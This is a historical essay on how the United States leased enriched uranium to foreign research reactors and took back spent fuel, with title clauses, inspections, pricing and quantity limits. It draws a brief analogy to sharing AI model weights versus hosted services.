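# Leased Nuclear Fuel and Take-Back Terms as a Model for Controlling Shared AI

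## Enriched uranium and the American offer to share it

In the 1950s the United States began to supply other countries with enriched uranium, the fuel for their first nuclear reactors. It leased them the fuel, kept legal ownership (title), and required them to send the spent fuel back. From the late 1950s it moved to selling the fuel, and relied instead on inspections and on rights written into its agreements. The United States faced a problem similar to that of anyone who wants to share a powerful AI system without losing control of it, and it left records of both approaches.

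### Enrichment and the 20 per cent line

Only about 0.7 per cent of mined uranium is U-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction by itself. Almost all the rest is U-238. Enrichment raises the share of U-235. In a modern plant, centrifuges spin uranium at very high speed, which moves the heavier U-238 to the outside. Operators draw it off and put the remaining material, which has slightly more U-235, through the process again. Most power reactors use fuel that is 3 to 5 per cent U-235, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American policy group. Weapon-grade uranium is typically above 90 per cent.

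The percentage matters because of critical mass, the amount of material needed to keep a chain reaction going. As enrichment falls, the critical mass rises, until a bomb would be too big to deliver. Governments class uranium below 20 per cent as low-enriched (LEU) and uranium at 20 per cent or above as highly enriched (HEU). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear material around the world, treats HEU as directly usable in a weapon and LEU as usable only after further work. Its inspectors plan around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which the possibility of building a bomb cannot be ruled out. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, gives the values as 25 kg of U-235 in HEU, 75 kg of U-235 in LEU, or 8 kg of plutonium. The uranium figures count only the weight of the U-235, so 100 kg of uranium at 20 per cent counts as 20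 kg.

The 20 per cent enrichment threshold comes from a decision American officials made in 1954 about what they were willing to send abroad. Nothing in the physics changes abruptly at that level.

### Research reactors and their spent fuel

They proposed to send fuel for research reactors abroad. A research reactor is built to produce neutrons, not electricity. Scientists use the neutrons to make radioactive isotopes for medicine and agriculture, to treat patients, and to study how materials behave under radiation. Students use the reactors to learn how to run one. The Atomic Energy Commission was the US agency that made and owned the country's nuclear material. In 1954 its director of reactor development, Lawrence Hafstad, surveyed the possible designs in a secret study, *Research Reactors for Foreign Application*. The simplest, the "water boiler", was a steel vessel of dissolved uranium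 salt that needed less than a kilogram of U-235. The "swimming pool" held metal-clad fuel plates in a large tank of water, which slowed the neutrons, carried off the heat and shielded the staff. Construction cost from under $100,000 to several million dollars.

A country could build a reactor that ran on natural uranium, but it would need graphite or heavy water, and the reactor would have to be larger and more expensive to supply as many neutrons. Enriched fuel made a good research reactor cheap, but a small country had no means of making the fuel itself.

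Spent fuel still matters for weapons because a reactor burns only some of its U-235, and some of the U-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which reprocessing can separate out for a bomb. Fuel with less U-235 is worse bomb material when fresh, but it contains more U-238 and so produces more plutonium. By Hafstad's figures, one 30-megawatt American reactor would produce less than 0.02 grams of plutonium a day with 93 per cent fuel and about 0.6 grams with 20 per cent fuel. Even at the higher rate, it would take some 36 years at full power to produce the IAEA's 8 kg. Glaser (2006), in *On the Proliferation Potential of Uranium Fuel for Research Reactors*, weighed the risk from fresh fuel against the risk from plutonium in reviewing why just under 20 per cent became the preferred enrichment for research reactors.

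### Why the government owned the fuel

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made all "fissionable material" within US jurisdiction the property of the new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), well before anyone planned to export it. Laboratories and hospitals could hold the material but not own it. The AEC could distribute it "without prejudice to its continued ownership", in amounts too small for a bomb, and had to recall it from any user who broke the safety rules or used it for a purpose not disclosed in the application. These terms already included most of what a lease does. The same section made export unlawful, so foreign users could not receive any.

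Eight years later, the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* kept government ownership and renamed the material "special nuclear material", meaning enriched uranium, plutonium and uranium-233. The AEC could now license private companies to possess it and charge them for its use. Every licence had to state that title stayed with the United States at all times. The Act also let the AEC take the material back from domestic users in a declared war or national emergency. Congress ended automatic government ownership in 1964, according to the notes in *42 U.S.C. Chapter 23*.

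The 1954 Act also allowed supply to other countries, provided the recipient first signed an agreement for cooperation. In that agreement, the recipient had to guarantee that it would maintain the agreed safeguards, would not use the material for weapons, weapons research or any other military purpose, and would not transfer it to unauthorised people or outside its jurisdiction. The President then had to find in writing that the arrangement posed no unreasonable risk, and a joint committee of Congress had thirty days to review it.

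That list does not include ownership. Congress called American title essential only "while such special nuclear material is within the United States", and the Act's section on foreign distribution does not mention title. The law therefore required something very like a lease at home but left the question open abroad. In the 1954 study, the Atomic Energy Commission staff assumed that foreign reactors would get their material "on a loan basis", though the Act did not require this. The assumption was natural for an agency whose domestic users were all borrowers already.

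### From a speech to agreements with single countries

On 8 December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations General Assembly that the nuclear powers contribute uranium and fissionable material from their stockpiles to an international atomic energy agency, for peaceful use. The proposal broke sharply with the policy of the Truman administration, which had tried to preserve the American monopoly for as long as it could. Brown and Glaser (2016), in *On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium*, find several motives behind the offer. It was partly propaganda, meant to calm fear of the atom at home and show a peaceful side of American policy abroad. There was also a commercial motive, since a country that bought an American research reactor might later buy an American power reactor. Eisenhower also believed that donations would barely affect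 the US weapons programme, while equal donations might hold back the Soviet one, which had less material to spare.

In May 1954, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, warned the American secretary of state that spreading power reactors around the world would increase the material available for weapons. American officials later accepted part of this argument. In a joint progress report, the State Department and AEC (1957) wrote that guarding the material foreign reactors produced now seemed at least as important as guarding the fuel sent to them.

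Negotiating an international agency would take years, so the United States made plans to help friendly countries in the meantime. The *Progress Report on Nuclear Energy Projects and Related Information Programs* (1954), from the Operations Coordinating Board, the committee that followed up national security decisions, noted a public announcement that the United States had set aside 100 kg of nuclear material for peaceful programmes. By January 1955 officials had drawn up "interim" programmes to help these countries one at a time. Under the plan in the board's *Special Report to the OCB on Information Planning on Nuclear Energy Projects* (1955), a country would sign an agreement for cooperation, pay for the reactor and the fuel elements, and get the enriched uranium for the reactor from the Atomic Energy Commission.

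By early 1957 the State Department and AEC counted 43 agreements with single countries under the interim programme. The IAEA had a statute but no working inspection system, and the Soviet Union had not accepted the idea of slowing the arms race by pooling weapons material. Control over shared fuel therefore depended on the terms the United States wrote into its own agreements. Those terms were almost untried, because no country had yet received a sizeable quantity of enriched material and American inspectors had not carried out any inspections under the agreements.

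### "Not of weapons quality"

In August 1954 the National Security Council, the President's senior advisers on defence and foreign policy, had set one condition on the fuel, that it should not be of weapons quality. American research reactors commonly ran on uranium enriched to 93 per cent, and a country that received the same fuel would have bomb material. The condition put part of the control in the material itself, so that part would hold even if a recipient broke its promises.

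But nobody had officially defined "weapons quality", and Hafstad's study had to do it. He began at the bottom of the scale. Below about 5 per cent U-235, by the estimate he used, no quantity of uranium could support a nuclear explosion. At 10 per cent, according to the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, it was unsuitable for any practical weapon, and Hafstad treated it as safe in any amount. Above 10 per cent he could not say that, so he proposed to limit the quantity instead. For the smallest amount of uranium that could yield an explosion of one kiloton (equal to a thousand tons of TNT), he gave an approximate formula:

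M = 2 / C^1.7

Here M is the total weight of uranium in kilograms and C is the fraction of it that is U-235. The formula gives 2 kg for pure U-235 and 31 kg for uranium enriched to 20 per cent, which contains about 6 kg of U-235. He recommended that no country hold more than the formula allowed. He admitted that 31 kg might in theory make one weapon, but thought it would take "the utmost ingenuity". One kiloton was also a strict test, since the first atomic bombs had yielded 15 to 20 kilotons.

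The enrichment limit was set at 20 per cent rather than 10 because the lower figure would have made the reactors worse. Moving from 93 to 20 per cent fuel meant loading only a fifth to a quarter more U-235; the core of one swimming-pool reactor went from 2.4 kg to 3.0 kg. At 10 per cent the requirement could double or triple, and power and cost would rise with it. Twenty per cent was a compromise that kept the reactors useful and the uranium of little use for a bomb, and the cap on quantity was meant to cover the remaining risk. The compromise also required new fuel. No American reactor ran on uranium of 10 to 20 per cent, and with the usual alloy the fuel elements would have needed five or ten times the volume. Hafstad pointed to a denser mixture of uranium oxide and aluminium, which had passed limited tests.

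He asked for 100 kg of contained U-235 to start the programme, enough for between three and fifty reactors and experimental assemblies. By his own formula, if all of it was supplied at 20 per cent enrichment, it was also enough for about sixteen crude one-kiloton weapons, so the safety of the scheme depended on keeping each share small.

Brown and Glaser describe how the limits on enrichment and quantity both lapsed. Many customers wanted uranium enriched to the full 20 per cent, and American firms sold them reactors whose cores typically held 20 to 30 kg of it, so a single reactor with its first refuelling could exceed 31 kg. In 1958 the United States also dropped the 20 per cent ceiling and began exporting weapon-grade fuel. The formula would have allowed about 2 kg of this fuel per country. Exports reached almost 2.7 tons in 1967 alone. Washington did not start a programme to return research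 reactors to low-enriched fuel until 1978, and it never revived the cap on quantity.

Specialists still disagree about whether 20 per cent is low enough. Several planned power reactors would use tons of uranium enriched to just below that limit, and in 2024 the physicist Scott Kemp and four colleagues argued in *Science* that such fuel could be used directly in a weapon. They suggested a limit of 10 to 12 per cent, the Union of Concerned Scientists reported. Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, found the argument unconvincing and thought it nearly ignored the harm to useful reactors. According to Lyman (2025), in *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium*, US laboratory reports call direct weapons use impractical but not impossible. That is close to Hafstad's conclusion, but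 his answer for 20 per cent uranium assumed kilograms per country rather than tons.

### Model weights and hosted services

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as writing text or computer code. A model's weights are a very large set of numbers that the developer's computers adjust during training until the model gives useful results. Running the model means loading the weights onto suitable chips and using them to compute an output from each new input. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can do this without the developer's help. Unlike reactor fuel, weights are not used up when the model runs, and a copy is as good as the original. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

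Other developers keep the weights and offer a hosted service. The model runs on computers that the provider controls, and users send requests and receive outputs over a network. The provider can refuse a request or close an account. In one respect, this is tighter control than a fuel lease, under which the uranium went abroad and the US government kept only the title. In both cases, the supplier wants others to benefit from something that would be dangerous to give up entirely, whether a few kilograms of U-235 or a model's weights. Both raise the question of whether a supplier can share the use of a technology while keeping control of what makes it work.

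## What the fuel leases required

A country that wanted American fuel first signed an agreement for cooperation, which limited how much uranium the country could hold and what it could do with it. It then signed a lease with the AEC that covered the price, delivery, loss and return of a particular batch. Turkey was the first to negotiate an agreement under the 1954 Act. Eisenhower (1955) welcomed it as a step in sharing peaceful technology in *Statement by the President on Approving a Proposed Agreement With Turkey*. A White House release of the same day gave the limit as 6 kg of U-235. Israel signed an agreement with the same limit two months later.

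### The agreement with Israel

The *Agreement for co-operation concerning civil uses of atomic energy* (1955), in the United Nations Treaty Series, ran for five years from 12 July 1955. The AEC committed to leasing Israel enriched uranium as the first and replacement fuel for research reactors, and for agreed experiments. Israel had to consult the AEC before it decided which reactors to build. Private organisations could run them, provided the Israeli government kept enough control over the fuel and the reactors to meet its obligations. The agreement did not cover power reactors, or reactors designed mainly to make plutonium.

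Israel could hold at most 6 kg of U-235 at any one time, in uranium enriched to no more than 20 per cent. At 20 per cent, that is 30 kg of uranium. The AEC could allow as much more as it thought the reactor needed to keep running while used fuel elements cooled in Israel or travelled back to the United States. Spent fuel is too radioactive to ship immediately, so an operator has to load fresh elements while the old ones are still on site. Without the extra allowance, the cooling fuel would have counted towards the 6 kg and the reactor might have had to stop.

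When a fuel element needed replacing, Israel had to return it to the AEC. Unless the two governments agreed otherwise, Israel could not alter the element's form or content after taking it out of the reactor. That ruled out reprocessing in Israel, so any plutonium in the spent fuel would go back to the United States with the uranium.

Israel also gave the guarantees against military use and unauthorised transfer that the 1954 Act required of every recipient. It could transfer material or equipment to another country only if the AEC approved and that country had its own agreement with the United States.

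To let the AEC check these promises, Israel had to keep records of the reactor's power levels and burn-up (how much of the fuel the reactor had used) and report on them once a year. If the AEC asked, Israel also had to let AEC representatives observe the leased material and the reactor "from time to time". The inspection clause set no number of visits and gave the Americans no express right to take samples or arrive unannounced. It also did not apply to any reactor that Israel might build without American help.

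When the agreement expired, Israel had to deliver all the leased fuel, used or unused, to a site in the United States that the AEC chose, and pay for the delivery. The text contains no penalty for failing to do so. It also has no clause letting the United States demand the fuel back before the five years were up, even if Israel broke its promises.

The expiry date could be extended. In late 1960 James Lay, the executive secretary of the National Security Council, circulated a progress report from the AEC and the State Department. *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* states that the United States had extended the agreements with Israel and five other countries for only two years because it wanted them to get their later supplies through the IAEA. Israel had only just completed its swimming-pool reactor by October 1960, so holding it to the original date would have made little sense.

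### Six kilograms and the amount needed for a weapon

Israel's basic allowance was 8 per cent of the 75 kg of contained U-235 that the IAEA defines as a significant quantity for low-enriched uranium. It was about a quarter of the 25 kg significant quantity for highly enriched uranium, but that comparison would matter only for a country that could enrich the leased uranium further.

Hafstad's limit of 31 kg of 20 per cent uranium was much stricter. That amount contains about 6.2 kg of U-235, just above the limit in the agreement. The two figures are so close that the negotiators probably took theirs from his study, directly or indirectly. By his reckoning, Israel's basic allowance would not quite make one crude weapon, even if Israel diverted all of it and wasted none.

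The extra allowance for fuel that was cooling or in transit weakened this protection. In April 1957 the State Department and AEC told the National Security Council that these "pipe-line" provisions tripled the amounts stated in the agreements. For Israel that would mean 18 kg of U-235, contained in 90 kg of uranium. That is still only 24 per cent of the IAEA's 75 kg, but nearly three times Hafstad's limit.

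The tripling was an estimate of how much uranium the United States would have to commit, and it does not mean that any country held three times its limit. Some of the extra fuel would have been on ships, and some in cooling ponds, where its radioactivity would have made the uranium hard to extract. But the agreement did not cap the extra allowance. The AEC decided its size, so the real limit on Israel's stock was the AEC's judgement of what the reactor needed.

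### What Japan paid

The Israeli agreement left the price of the fuel to later negotiation, but Japan's first lease contains full terms. That lease, the *Agreement of Lease of Special Nuclear Material* (23 November 1956), is in The World and Japan Database, a Japanese archive of diplomatic documents. It covered about 10 kg of uranium, enriched to between 19.5 and 20 per cent and containing 2 kg of U-235. The fuel was for a water-boiler reactor made by the American company North American Aviation and located at Tokai-mura.

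Japan hired an American contractor to prepare the fuel, and the AEC supplied the contractor with uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants work with. An analyst chosen by both governments measured the enrichment, and the contractor certified the quantity. Japan took delivery at an American port and signed a receipt. From then on it was responsible for the uranium's safekeeping and for any loss or destruction, "however caused". It also agreed to cover the United States against every liability arising from the fuel, including third-party claims. If Japan accidentally lost or destroyed a significant amount, the AEC would lease it more uranium.

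Japan paid two charges to the AEC for the uranium:

Use charge per year = 4% × value of the uranium at delivery

Consumption charge = value at delivery − value at return

Both values in the consumption charge came from the price list in force at delivery, so later price changes would not affect the bill. The bill therefore depends on what the AEC was charging in late 1956, and on whether that price was per gram of uranium or per gram of U-235.

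In August 1955, AEC chairman Lewis Strauss announced a price of $25 per gram of contained U-235 for uranium enriched to 20 per cent, according to a newspaper report from Geneva in Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive. Eisenhower approved a lower price, about $16, on 16 November 1956, a week before Japan signed its lease. The State Department and AEC gave the new price only as "per gram", but they compared it directly with the earlier $25, which implies the same unit.

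A July 1957 presidential statement, in The American Presidency Project, supports reading the $16 as the price of a gram of U-235 rather than a gram of 20 per cent uranium. It valued 100,000 kg of U-235 at about $1.7 billion at November 1956 prices, or about $17 a gram. If a gram of 20 per cent uranium had cost $16, the U-235 in it would have cost $80 a gram.

At $16 a gram, Japan's 2 kg of U-235 was worth $32,000, and the use charge came to $1,280 a year. The consumption charge depended on how much U-235 the reactor burned. If it burned 5 per cent, or 100 grams, which is probably too high for such a small reactor, Japan would owe about $1,600. The charge would actually be slightly higher, because the remaining uranium would be less enriched and the AEC charged less for less enriched material. Over three years the two charges would add up to about $5,440, or 17 per cent of what the uranium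 was worth. Japan also had to pay for preparing, shipping and reprocessing the fuel.

This way of charging gave both governments a reason to measure the fuel when it left and again when it came back. But the consumption charge was the same whether the reactor had burned the missing U-235 or someone had removed it. To tell the difference, the AEC would need operating records like those Israel had to keep, because the energy a reactor has produced shows roughly how much U-235 it should have burned.

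The charges also could not have deterred a government that wanted a bomb. If all of Japan's fuel disappeared, Japan would owe $32,000. At the same price, Israel's full 6 kg was worth $96,000. A lease that the Netherlands signed in March 1960 explicitly covered fuel elements that the Dutch could not return because of loss, theft or total destruction. They had to pay the list price for the uranium, as if they had bought it, and the yearly charge would then stop.

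Under the 1956 lease, Japan had to return the fuel by 30 September 1960 unless the two governments agreed otherwise. A second lease, signed in May 1957, had the same deadline. On 24 August 1960, an exchange of letters between officials extended the second lease's deadline to 30 September 1968. The fuel from the 1956 lease may also have stayed in Japan, because a lease signed in October 1964 still contains a clause leaving the 1956 arrangement unaffected.

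These extensions took little more than a letter and a reply, so the return dates did not do much to limit how long a country kept its fuel. But the dates left the decision to the United States. If the AEC did not answer Japan's letter, Japan had to send the fuel back.

### Where the leases mention title

Neither the Israeli agreement nor the 1956 Japanese lease has a clause on who owns the fuel. The word "lease" implies that the United States owned it, and the duty to return the fuel and the yearly charge for using it are consistent with that. The 1956 lease comes closest to addressing ownership in its liability clause, which lists "ownership" among the possible grounds for a claim against the United States. The 1954 Act did not settle who owned the fuel either.

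The Dutch leases gained an express clause on title to the fuel during 1960. The Dutch government printed several of these leases together in *Overeenkomst tussen het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden en de Verenigde Staten van Amerika* (1965), an issue of its treaty series, the *Tractatenblad*. The lease of 17 March 1960, which supplied fuel for a research reactor at Petten, has no title clause. The fuel arrived in June. On 28 December the two governments cancelled the March lease and put the same fuel under a new one, whose fourth article provides that title "shall at all times be and remain in the Government of the United States". A lease of March 1961, for a reactor at Delft, repeats the clause.

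So the same uranium was on lease for about six months without a title clause and then continued with one. Under the March terms the Dutch already had to pay 4 per cent a year, bear the liability and return the used fuel. They could not pass the fuel to unauthorised people or send it out of the country. The December lease added several practical controls along with title:

- The Dutch had to keep the fuel at Petten unless the AEC agreed in writing to another location.
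- They could not blend it with other material without the AEC's consent.
- They had to open their records to the AEC on reasonable notice.
- Either side could cancel the lease if the other failed to meet its obligations.

These additions probably mattered more than the title clause. They restricted what the Dutch could do with the fuel and let the AEC end the lease after a breach, neither of which a statement of ownership does by itself.

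The fuel at Petten was also far outside the Israeli limits. It was 89.74 per cent U-235, and the first delivery was 5.3 kg of uranium containing 4.7 kg of U-235. Hafstad's formula would have allowed only about 2.4 kg of uranium at that enrichment. The AEC was writing stricter leases while supplying material much better suited to a bomb.

Japan's later leases also have title clauses, but with an exception. In the *Special Nuclear Material Lease Agreement* (1961), title stays with the United States "except as otherwise may be agreed". Japan wanted to be able to buy some of the fuel later, and a letter signed the same day confirmed that the wording allowed this. According to the letter, a purchase should present no difficulty as long as the AEC kept selling reactor fuel.

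The AEC also does not seem to have thought it urgent to put American ownership in writing for fuel already abroad. The 1961 lease replaced Japan's other existing arrangements but left the 1956 and 1957 leases in place. The *Lease Agreement for Special Nuclear Material* (1964) did not replace them either.

The duties attached to the fuel kept growing. Under the 1964 lease, Japan had to keep leased material physically separate from its other uranium and plutonium. If it could no longer use the material for the agreed purpose, it had to tell the AEC and send it back. The *Lease Agreement for Special Nuclear Material* (1970) required a physical inventory at least once a year. It gave the AEC access to the material at all reasonable times and let it run its own inventory tests, including by taking samples. If Japan shipped the material to anyone else, it had to make sure the AEC kept these rights.

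| Document | American title | Ending it after a breach | American access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, agreement of 1955 | No clause | No clause | Annual reports; visits on request |
| Japan, lease of 1956 | No clause | No clause | Left to the agreement for cooperation |
| Netherlands, lease of March 1960 | No clause | Only if both sides agree | Left to the agreement for cooperation |
| Netherlands, lease of December 1960 | Yes | Either side may cancel | Records, on reasonable notice |
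| Japan, lease of 1961 | Yes, unless both sides agree otherwise | Either side may cancel | Records, on reasonable notice |
| Japan, lease of 1964 | Yes, unless both sides agree otherwise | Either side may cancel | Records, for financial audit |
| Japan, lease of 1970 | Yes, unless both sides agree otherwise | AEC may end it if Japan does not correct a failure within 30 days of notice | Records, yearly inventory, access to the material, testing |

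By 1970 the American claim could also be to an amount of uranium recorded in an account, because nobody could pick out the leased atoms once a user had mixed them with uranium from elsewhere. Under the 1970 lease, if everyone involved signed an agreement within 120 days, the United States would own a share of the mixture, calculated from the leased uranium that had gone into it. Otherwise the AEC would normally treat Japan as having bought the leased uranium, and title would pass to Japan once it paid.

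### Shipments and inspections to 1960

The amount of U-235 on offer grew from the original 100 kg to about 200 kg by August 1955. In February 1956 Eisenhower made another 20,000 kg available to other countries, and by July 1957 the total had reached 50,000 kg.

By mid-October 1960, the United States had shipped abroad less than 2 per cent of the U-235 that Eisenhower had made available. According to the AEC and State Department figures that Lay circulated, it sent 486 kg under its agreements with other countries before July 1959 and another 339 kg between then and mid-October 1960. The total, 825 kg, was spread over many countries and equalled eleven of the IAEA's significant quantities for low-enriched uranium.

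The 825 kg of U-235 was in about 20,100 kg of uranium, an average enrichment of only 4 per cent. Most of the uranium by weight was therefore not research-reactor fuel at 20 per cent, and much of it must have been low-enriched, like the fuel for power reactors. Not all of it was on lease, as the AEC could sell power-reactor fuel. The total also included small batches of highly enriched fuel, such as the one at Petten.

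By October 1960, American inspection rights covered 62 facilities in 23 countries. The AEC and State Department had no inspections to report in early 1957, but they now wrote that inspections were continuing "on normal schedules without incident". They did not say how many visits had taken place or what the inspectors measured. The statement is evidence that governments were letting inspectors in, but weaker evidence that the inspectors would have noticed a few kilograms of missing material.

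The United States meant its inspections to be temporary. In April 1960 the IAEA's board provisionally approved an inspection system for reactors producing up to 100 megawatts of heat, but not yet for reprocessing plants or large power reactors. At the agency's conference that September, eight countries supported talks on letting the IAEA take over the American inspections. The United States offered four of its own reactors as test sites to show that international inspection did not threaten a country's sovereignty. India and the Soviet bloc opposed the system, but the conference backed it by more than two to one.

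### What ownership added

Most of the controls in the Israeli agreement would have worked just as well if Israel had bought the fuel. The ban on military use applied to anything the United States transferred "by lease, sale, or otherwise". The limits on quantity and enrichment depended on what the AEC chose to ship. Inspection did not require ownership either, since American representatives could observe the performance of an Israeli-owned reactor, and the IAEA was preparing to inspect fuel and reactors it did not own.

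Ownership mainly added a simple way to get the fuel back. Under a lease, the fuel was due back on a fixed date, and the AEC did not have to show that the recipient had done anything wrong. A sale contract could also have required the buyer to return the fuel, but the buyer would expect a refund for the remaining uranium. In the Japanese example, with 5 per cent of the U-235 burned, the refund would be about $30,400. Under the lease, Japan had never paid that money, so the AEC had nothing to refund.

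Leasing also meant that the AEC kept accounts for fuel after delivering it. Under the leases from December 1960 onwards, it kept a running account for each lessee, calculated the use charge from the daily balance, and required reports of any loss or consumption. A seller who has been paid has less reason to keep track of the fuel. But safeguards also depend on records, which a government could require from a buyer, so ownership reinforced this control but was not necessary for it.

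Legal title might also have helped the United States if the fuel reached someone who had never signed an agreement. An owner can ordinarily claim property from whoever holds it, while a contract binds only the parties who made it. If leased uranium turned up in a third country, the United States could claim the uranium as its own, as well as object that the original recipient had broken its agreement.

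However, either claim would be hard to enforce against a foreign government. Japan's ambassador wrote to the AEC in 1956 that a clause about members of Congress should not be read as placing Japan under the jurisdiction of American courts without its consent, and the AEC agreed. The Dutch lease of December 1960 sent factual disputes to three arbitrators, but they could not physically recover the fuel. Once the uranium was at Tokai-mura or Petten, the United States needed the cooperation of the Japanese or Dutch government to get it back, regardless of the lease's terms on title.

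## The return of spent fuel

When a reactor operator returns spent fuel to the supplier, two materials that could be used in a bomb leave the country: U-235 that the reactor did not burn and plutonium that formed while it was running. The leftover U-235 is the bigger risk in research reactors with highly enriched fuel, while plutonium is the bigger risk in power reactors. The United States kept taking back research-reactor fuel, with interruptions, long after it had stopped leasing that fuel, but it never took back power-reactor fuel on any significant scale.

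### Leftover uranium and new plutonium

A small 1-megawatt research reactor running at full power all year would make about 7 grams of plutonium, at the rate Hafstad estimated for a reactor with 20 per cent fuel. It would take about 1,100 years to make 8 kg, the IAEA's significant quantity.

A large power reactor makes 8 kg of plutonium in about two weeks. A plant that generates 1,000 megawatts of electricity produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat and discharges roughly 20 tonnes of spent fuel a year. About 1 per cent of that is plutonium, so a year's spent fuel contains some 200 kg, or 25 significant quantities. Most of the difference from Hafstad's reactor comes from the plant's size. But the plant's fuel also contains far more U-238 for each atom of U-235, and it makes roughly ten times as much plutonium for the same amount of heat.

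Research reactors leave a lot of U-235 unburned. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1994), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, lists the main reactor at Petten in the Netherlands as using 35.6 kg of U-235 a year at a power of 45 megawatts. A reactor burns about 1.25 grams of U-235 a day for each megawatt of heat it produces, so even at full power every day, Petten could not have burned more than about 20 kg a year. At least 15 kg, or 60 per cent of a significant quantity, would have come out in the spent fuel each year, still highly enriched.

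The radioactivity that makes spent fuel hard to steal or process fades over decades, so old fuel in a university's storage pool loses this protection.

### The offer to buy plutonium

By 1957 the State Department and AEC were at least as worried about the material that foreign reactors produced as about the fuel they received. The six Western European countries forming the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) had proposed to build 15,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by the end of 1967. At the modern rate of about 200 kg of plutonium per 1,000 megawatts, those plants would have made 3 tonnes a year, or 375 significant quantities.

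The United States responded in part by offering to buy the plutonium. Under terms that Eisenhower approved in November 1956, it would pay $12 a gram for plutonium metal made in reactors that ran on American U-235, and it promised to use the plutonium only for peaceful purposes. At that price, a large modern power reactor would have earned about $2.4 million a year, and a 1-megawatt research reactor less than $90.

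The offer gave an electricity company a commercial reason to part with its plutonium. It would not have persuaded a government that wanted a bomb, since 8 kg of plutonium was worth only $96,000. The price was for plutonium metal, so somebody first had to reprocess the fuel. The AEC was willing to do this for foreign customers, but it hoped private companies would take over. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Fuel Reprocessing*, the AEC announced in March 1957 that it meant to withdraw from reprocessing.

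### From the reactor to South Carolina

After leaving the reactor, fuel elements cooled in a pool of water until a shipper could handle them. Workers then loaded them into a cask, a heavy shielded container built to survive a severe accident. In a 1994 plan for European fuel, GAO counted 28 elements to a full cask. The average element weighed about 5 kg, so a full cask carried around 140 kg of fuel.

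Most casks crossed the ocean to Charleston, South Carolina. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *Supplement Analysis for the Foreign Research Reactor Spent Nuclear Fuel Acceptance Program* (2019) puts the voyage from Yokohama at about 33 days through the Panama Canal, or 53 days around the Cape of Good Hope. The agency, part of the US Department of Energy, found that dock crews unloaded a cask in about 25 minutes instead of the hour its planners had assumed. Radiation two metres from the shipping containers averaged about a tenth of the legal limit.

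The casks went from the port by road or rail to the Savannah River Site, a government complex that had made plutonium for American weapons. Until the late 1980s, workers there dissolved the fuel and chemically separated the remaining uranium, and the radioactive waste stayed at the site. The reactor operator paid $1,000 per kilogram of spent fuel, or about $140,000 for a full cask, and received a credit towards fresh highly enriched fuel.

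These terms were cheap because the United States was already reprocessing fuel for its weapons programme, and adding a little foreign fuel cost almost nothing. By 1994 the foreign fuel would need its own storage and disposal, at a preliminary estimate of $3,500 per kilogram. The old credit also had a drawback, since operators could spend it only on more HEU.

Title to purchased fuel passed back to the United States during the journey, and the timing determined who would pay for an accident. Under the rules of May 1996, the Energy Department took ownership once the fuel was unloaded at an American port. Within weeks it had to take ownership earlier for fuel from poorer countries, because it could not find shipowners willing to carry that fuel without American liability cover. The Department of Energy's *Revised Record of Decision for the Environmental Impact Statement* (2008) extended this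 change to rich countries. Insurers had begun asking for extra cover that cost about $50,000 per participant, and one reactor had refused to join a shipment. The department noted that the timing of the transfer made no difference to how anyone handled the fuel.

### A duty becomes an offer

After the United States switched from leasing the fuel to selling it, it still accepted returns under what became known as the Off-Site Fuels Policy. Official accounts differ on when this policy began. The Department of Energy's *Record of Decision for the Final Environmental Impact Statement* (1996) places the switch in 1964, with most earlier agreements providing for leases and most later ones for sales. GAO wrote that the government began taking back spent HEU in 1968.

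Galan and Jackson (2019), in *History of the U.S. Origin Program and its Current End State*, write that the United States started accepting foreign spent fuel in 1958, so the returns cannot have begun in 1968. The two worked in the office that ran the later return programme, and they describe the Off-Site Fuels Policy as a series of notices in the government's official gazette. Probably, sales replaced leases in 1964, and in 1968 the AEC set formal terms for taking back fuel it had sold. The gap of about four years would make sense, because fuel sold in 1964 had to spend time in a reactor and then cool before it could be returned.

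The change allowed the supplier to stop taking fuel back. A lease obliged the user to return the fuel, so the AEC had to be ready to receive it, but a policy could expire even if the buyers' pools were still full of American fuel. The offer for HEU expired on 31 December 1988, and a similar offer for LEU, added in 1986, expired on 31 December 1992.

### Full storage pools

The timing was bad for the American programme, begun in 1978, to convert research reactors abroad from HEU to LEU. Converting was expensive and usually made the reactor less useful for research. From the beginning, operators had told the Energy Department that they would convert only if it kept taking their spent fuel. According to GAO, 12 of the 41 larger foreign reactors that used American fuel had fully converted by January 1994.

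The United States wanted other countries to convert their research reactors from HEU, but it had converted few at home. The Energy Department leased HEU to 35 reactors at US universities, and only five of those had converted. The four research reactors that the department ran itself still used HEU. Take-back was therefore one of the few things Washington could offer in exchange for conversion abroad.

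The department let the policy lapse because it had not finished the environmental studies needed to renew it. In 1991 it published a short assessment that found no significant impact. Environmental groups objected, and the department did little more until April 1992, when it announced that it would phase out reprocessing and began an internal review. In 1993 it decided to prepare a full environmental impact statement, which took until 1996.

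Meanwhile the pools were filling up. In September 1993 the director of BR2, a large Belgian research reactor, wrote to the department that the reactor would have to shut down unless 144 spent elements left its pool by the end of the year. BR2's operator was negotiating to have them reprocessed at Dounreay in Scotland, but offered to reconsider if the department guaranteed by 1 October to take them. The department did not reply, and the operator signed the contract. Later that month the Energy Secretary approved an emergency plan to accept the fuel, and the department offered up to $600,000 to get BR2 out of the contract, but the operator kept to it. The operator of a German reactor sent another 132 elements to Dounreay that autumn and said he could no longer rely on the Americans to renew the policy.

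The United States could not legally prevent this, because its agreement with Euratom allowed members to reprocess American fuel within the community without American consent. Dounreay separated the leftover HEU, which could then go into new reactor fuel, so the material the United States most wanted out of circulation went back into trade.

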